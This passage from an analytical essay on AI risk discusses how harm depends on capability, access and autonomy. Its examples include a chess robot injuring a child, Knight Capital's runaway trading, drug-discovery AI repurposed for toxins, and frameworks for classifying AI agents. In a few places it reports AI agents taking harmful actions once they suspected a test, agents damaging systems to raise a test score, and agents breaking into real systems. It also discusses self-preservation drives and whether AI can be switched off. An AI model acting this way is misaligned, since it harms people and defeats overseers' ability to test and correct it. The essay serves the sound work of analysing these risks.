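The agent might also behave differently because it suspects a test. In Anthropic's replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Nobody knows whether they would have held back in a real setting. A cheesecake task is easier to test in a real setting than hacking, because researchers can run it in an actual office, where a failure means only that a colleague loses a tub of cream cheese.

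## How danger depends on capability, access and autonomy

An agent willing to take a colleague's cream cheese could do far more damage, for the same reason, if it had hacking tools and an open network connection. The harm a system can do therefore depends on its capability, its access, and how long it runs before a person steps in, as well as on its goal.

### Two sizes of harm

Simple machines with a single job already injure people and lose large sums of money. Richard Loosemore, in his dispute with Rob Bensinger, nevertheless concluded that dumb AIs "are not an existential threat", because they would never become powerful.

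Both claims can be true, because only extreme harms count as "existential". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) discusses "P(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. "Doom" here generally includes human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and the collapse of civilisation. A machine that kills a factory worker does serious harm, but not on that scale.

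The evidence for the two claims also differs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that there is no standard way to calculate P(doom), and that estimates rely on theory and judgment about events that have never happened. Accidents with simple machines, by contrast, leave injuries, video footage and financial records.

Loosemore's claim is plausible for a machine that would have to gain power by outwitting people, but people can also give a machine power. A crude program that launches a country's nuclear missiles whenever a sensor reading crosses a threshold could cause a catastrophe without understanding anything.

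### A finger and a box of peppers

Omohundro's dangerous chess robot was hypothetical, but in July 2022 a real chess robot broke a seven-year-old boy's finger at a tournament in Moscow. The BBC's *Chess robot breaks seven-year-old boy's finger during Moscow Open* describes a video in which the robot takes one of the boy's pieces, the boy makes his own move, and the robot grabs his finger. Four adults rushed to free him.

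Officials offered two explanations. *Chess-playing robot breaks boy's finger at Moscow tournament* (Angelova and McCluskey, 2022) quotes the president of the city's chess federation as saying that the operators had apparently "overlooked some flaws". International Business Times quotes a national chess official who thought the boy had broken a safety rule by not waiting for the robot to finish. Both explanations can be true, because a machine is flawed if its safety depends on a seven-year-old waiting his turn. The robot's many earlier matches without incident were weak evidence of safety if most of its opponents had waited.

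The robot could injure the boy because its gripper was strong enough to break a bone and his hand was within its reach. The same chess program on a screen couldn't have hurt him, and making it better at chess wouldn't have made the robot more dangerous.

In November 2023, an industrial robot crushed a robotics company worker to death while he was inspecting it at a vegetable packaging plant in South Korea. According to the first account, which The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) took from the Yonhap news agency, the robot had apparently failed to tell him apart from the boxes of peppers it was stacking.

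Police gave a different account in CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023). The head of the investigation said the robot had no advanced AI and simply picked up boxes and put them on pallets. Another official, who was not named, said security footage showed the man approaching with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the machine. He denied that the robot had confused a human with a box. Police were still investigating technical defects and human error at the time, so neither account settles the cause.

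If the second official was right, the robot may have detected the box correctly but been unable to detect that a man was holding it. A more capable robot that recognised people and stopped for them would then have been safer. Greater capability often makes machines that work near people less dangerous.

### Knight Capital and the order that never finished

On 1 August 2012, software at the American stockbroker Knight Capital bought and sold shares for 45 minutes without recognising that it had already filled its orders. The firm lost over $460 million. SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the failure through several years of small mistakes:

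1. Knight's software divided each incoming "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the market. One function, called Power Peg, relied on a running count of the shares traded to know when to stop.
2. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counting step to an earlier point in the software and didn't test Power Peg again.
3. In July 2012, Knight installed new software that reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new software to one of the eight servers.
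4. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked properly. On the eighth, the switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer had a working count.

The server turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades, about 19,000 per order. Another part of Knight's system detected that the orders had been filled, but the software sending them never received that information.

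This case is relevant to the cheesecake proposal because each of the 212 orders set a bounded goal of trading a certain number of shares and then stopping. Soares's broom overfills its cauldron because it can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full, whereas Knight's software kept trading because it had lost count of the shares it had traded. The cheesecake AI must also have some record that the judge has accepted a cake. If it lost that record, it would bake again, even if its goal gave no credit for a second cheesecake.

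Knight had chances to prevent or limit the loss. Its systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails about the error before the market opened, but these weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account collecting the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block new orders. If the losses built up evenly, each minute cost about $10 million. An automatic check that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones might have stopped the trading within a minute or two.

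The harm spread beyond Knight, but only within the stock market. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume, and the price moved by over 10%. Some other traders got worse prices as a result, and some got better ones.

SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle charges under the "market access rule", which requires brokers to control the risks of their direct connection to the market. The focus on access seems right, because old code with a faulty counter is harmless on a disconnected computer. It became expensive because Knight had connected it to a market where it could trade several billion dollars of shares in dozens of stocks.

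### When people supply the aim

Misuse is the other kind of harm that needs no motive in the machine. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues described how a thought experiment for a security conference became a computer demonstration. Urbina worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which used AI to look for new medicines and normally used toxicity data to avoid dangerous side effects. For the experiment, the team used the AI to look for toxic molecules instead.

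According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the software proposed 40,000 substances in under six hours, including known chemical weapons and many new molecules that might be toxic. Urbina found it surreal how much the output resembled the company's ordinary work.

Nobody was hurt, because the result was only a list of molecules. Making a weapon from one of them would have taken a laboratory, materials and skilled people, none of which the software could supply. The software could do little except propose molecules, but this narrowness gave no protection, because that was the ability a poisoner would want. It could also become dangerous without a new goal of its own, since people can easily change the aim of a tool.

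| Case | What the machine was for | What made the harm possible |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow chess robot | Moving chess pieces | A strong gripper within reach of a child |
| South Korean packing robot | Stacking boxes | Powerful arms, and apparently no way to recognise a person |
| Knight Capital | Filling customers' orders | A faulty count, a live market connection and no automatic stop |
| Drug-discovery software | Proposing medicines | People who reversed its aim (nobody made a weapon) |

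### The giant cheesecake fallacy

Before the cheesecake thread, Yudkowsky (2008) had already named a mistake in reasoning about AI after a cheesecake, in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Someone reasons that a more intelligent baker can make a larger cheesecake, that a superintelligence could therefore make cheesecakes the size of cities, and that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The mistake is to infer what a system will do from what it could do, without considering whether it would have any reason to do it.

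LessWrong's *Giant cheesecake fallacy* gives a pessimistic argument that we shouldn't build a powerful AI because it could wipe out humanity, and an optimistic one that we should because it could develop medicines that save millions of lives. Both arguments rely on the unstated assumption that the AI would decide to do these things.

Yudkowsky also saw the same fallacy in the argument that Friendly AI is impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite its own code and remove any constraint. He agreed that it could, but said he wouldn't knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he doesn't currently want people to die. An AI may have just as little reason to change its goal.

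The philosopher Colin Allen takes Yudkowsky to be accusing anyone who predicts a strongly utopian or dystopian outcome from superhuman AI of a mistake. On that reading, Yudkowsky's own later warnings in *AGI Ruin* would make the same mistake. But the mistake is to leave out the AI's motive, so people who argue for a motive haven't made it. Omohundro may overstate how widely his argument about instrumental goals applies, but he does argue for a motive. The anonymous critic in the thread also supplied a motive, since the virus was meant to change the judge's mind.

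Manfred's reasoning is incomplete in the opposite way. He infers from the AI's small goal that its effects will be small, without considering which means would serve the goal best. To predict what a system will do, we need to know both its motive and the means available to it.

The fallacy is a useful check on predictions about what a machine will choose, but it doesn't help with the chess robot or Knight's software, because neither wanted anything. An accident happens if a machine can do harm and the wrong situation eventually comes up. For example, a robot arm that can break a finger will probably break one if enough children play chess against it.

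Whether a system that could be misused will be misused depends on what its users want. The argument "This software could design poisons, so somebody will use it for that" is weak if the only users are three trusted chemists, but much stronger if anyone can download the software, because some people do want poisons. A company that gives a capable system to millions of strangers can't reassure them by showing that the system has no harmful goals.

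### Four dimensions of an agent

These cases call for a way of describing systems that doesn't reduce danger to intelligence or to goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5:

- **Autonomy (A)** is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. At A.1, a system automates a single task and a person directly oversees the rest. At A.5, it does everything without oversight.
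- **Efficacy (E)** is how much the system can change its surroundings, adjusted for how much those surroundings matter to people.
- **Goal complexity (GC)** is how complicated a goal the system can pursue. At GC.1, it pursues one goal fairly directly. At GC.4, it can break a goal into many subgoals and balance them against each other.
- **Generality (G)** is the range of tasks it can do, from a single game at G.1 to every human cognitive task at G.5.

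One way to determine efficacy is with a grid. In a "mediated" environment, the system affects the outside world only through people, as when a chatbot gives advice.

| What the system can do there | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only observe | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |
| Make minor changes | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Make substantial, lasting changes | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Come close to full control | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

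Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored the first three systems in the next table themselves. The other rows are estimates based on their definitions.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| Waymo self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Chess program on a screen | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
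| Moscow chess robot | A.3 | E.3 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| Coding agent in 2026 | A.3 to A.4 | E.3 or higher | GC.4 | G.3 to G.4 |
| The cheesecake AI | A.4 | E.3, perhaps rising to E.5 | GC.4 or higher | G.4 to G.5 |

The chess program and the chess robot differ only in efficacy, which explains the broken finger. The coding agent's efficacy depends mostly on what its owner connects it to. An agent that can do little harm while editing a copy of some software on an isolated machine could do a great deal with passwords for a hospital's servers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that a profile describes a particular deployment, and that new tools or memory can change it even when the underlying model stays the same.

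The cheesecake AI scores high on almost everything. One robot in one kitchen can make only minor changes to the world, which gives E.3, but a superhuman AI that can ask its judge for more resources may not stay at that level. Its score for goal complexity is high even though it only has to make a dessert, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel measure the complexity of the goals a system *can* handle. They count a goal as more complex if it involves trade-offs or constraints such as "achieve X without letting Y happen", so moonbatmemehack's clauses about cost, deadlines and property law make the goal more complex. The goal "make as many cheesecakes as possible" would be simpler but much more dangerous.

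Goal complexity isn't a measure of danger. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use it mainly to indicate how hard it is to verify that a system is doing what people want. People can check an AI's summary of a document against one written by a person, but a plan that balances a dozen aims over several months is much harder to judge.

None of the four dimensions covers how much is at stake in the goal or whether the goal can ever be completed. Leaving out the stakes is sensible, since the Hugging Face agents did great damage over a test score. Leaving out whether the goal can be completed is more questionable. If Drexler is right that the dangerous instrumental goals go with unlimited final goals, two agents with identical profiles could seek very different amounts of power. Someone using the scheme to decide how closely to watch a system would want to add boundedness as a fifth dimension.

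The efficacy score also combines capability with access, which can hide a danger. A superhuman system with full control of a simulated world scores E.3, the same as a weak robot arm in a real kitchen. If the simulation has a leak, the system could jump to E.5, while the arm's score would stay the same. A safety inspector would want to know the separate numbers for capability and access.

Knight's software doesn't fit the grid well. Its orders reached the market without a person passing them on, so its environment wasn't mediated, but it wasn't simulated or physical either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the grid as initial guidance that needs refinement, and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could be added. Knight's failure, which lasted 45 minutes, is a good argument for including speed, because a human clerk with the same confused instructions might have placed only a few dozen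 bad orders before somebody noticed.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think that highly specialised agents can cause significant trouble in their own field but are unlikely to do so across many sectors. Knight's losses fit this view, because the software could only trade shares. The drug-discovery software fits less well, because although its ability is narrow, people could use a new poison to do harm far outside the pharmaceutical industry.

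### Tool or agent

Experts also disagree about what kind of thing AI is. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning and found two clusters of beliefs. People in the first cluster tended to see AI as a controllable tool. They believed that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those in the second tended to see AI as an uncontrollable agent, and believed that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves and that researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

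These patterns are correlations, and Field doesn't report how many people are in each camp. The table shows some of the answers. The last three columns are averages on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
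| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers and academics were about half a point apart on whether future AIs will be mere tools, and even closer on self-preservation. They were more than one and a half points apart on whether people can always switch AIs off. The two groups seem to disagree more about whether people can stop machines than about whether machines will have goals. However, only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came through a single fellowship programme.

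It also doesn't follow that if AI remains a tool, the off switch will work in time. Knight's software was clearly a tool with no goals, and its owners still failed to stop it for 45 minutes.

Field also found that many experts didn't know the safety literature. Only 21% were at least fairly familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Omohundro's argument, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The paper's abstract misreports the 21% as the share who had heard of the term at all.) People who knew more about the idea were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain much of the scepticism.

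The evidence for that is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. When Field gave respondents a short passage to read, in some cases by a well-known person who warns about AI, their opinions hardly changed. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the unfamiliarity explanation. The survey also had a response rate of about 10%, and it was done before the agents broke into real systems in 2026.

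### What the law looks at

The European Union's AI Act (2024) treats a system's job and a model's abilities separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite the Act as an example of risk-proportionate regulation, which imposes stricter duties where the risks are greater. The Act normally treats AI systems as high-risk if they are for sensitive uses it lists, such as hiring, education and credit scoring.

Article 6(3) makes an exception for listed systems that don't pose a significant risk of harm. A system can qualify if it is intended for a "narrow procedural task". A program that finds duplicate job applications could qualify, but one that builds profiles of the applicants couldn't, because the exception never covers profiling. The test concerns the system's role in decisions about people, not how capable it is, so a duplicate-finder could qualify even if the company built it on a model that can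 also write software or run a business.

Separate rules for general-purpose models cover that possibility. They apply to any model that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, whatever product it ends up in, so a developer must still follow them if one customer uses the model only for baking. Developers of the most powerful models have extra duties.

The two sets of rules also take effect at different times. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to follow a year later, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys.

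Baking isn't a listed use, so the cheesecake AI wouldn't need the exception for narrow tasks. A general AI with free access to a company's bank account, whose only task is to order a birthday card, probably wouldn't need it either. The rules for general-purpose models would apply to the developer of the underlying model, but they don't directly limit which bank accounts a customer connects the AI to.
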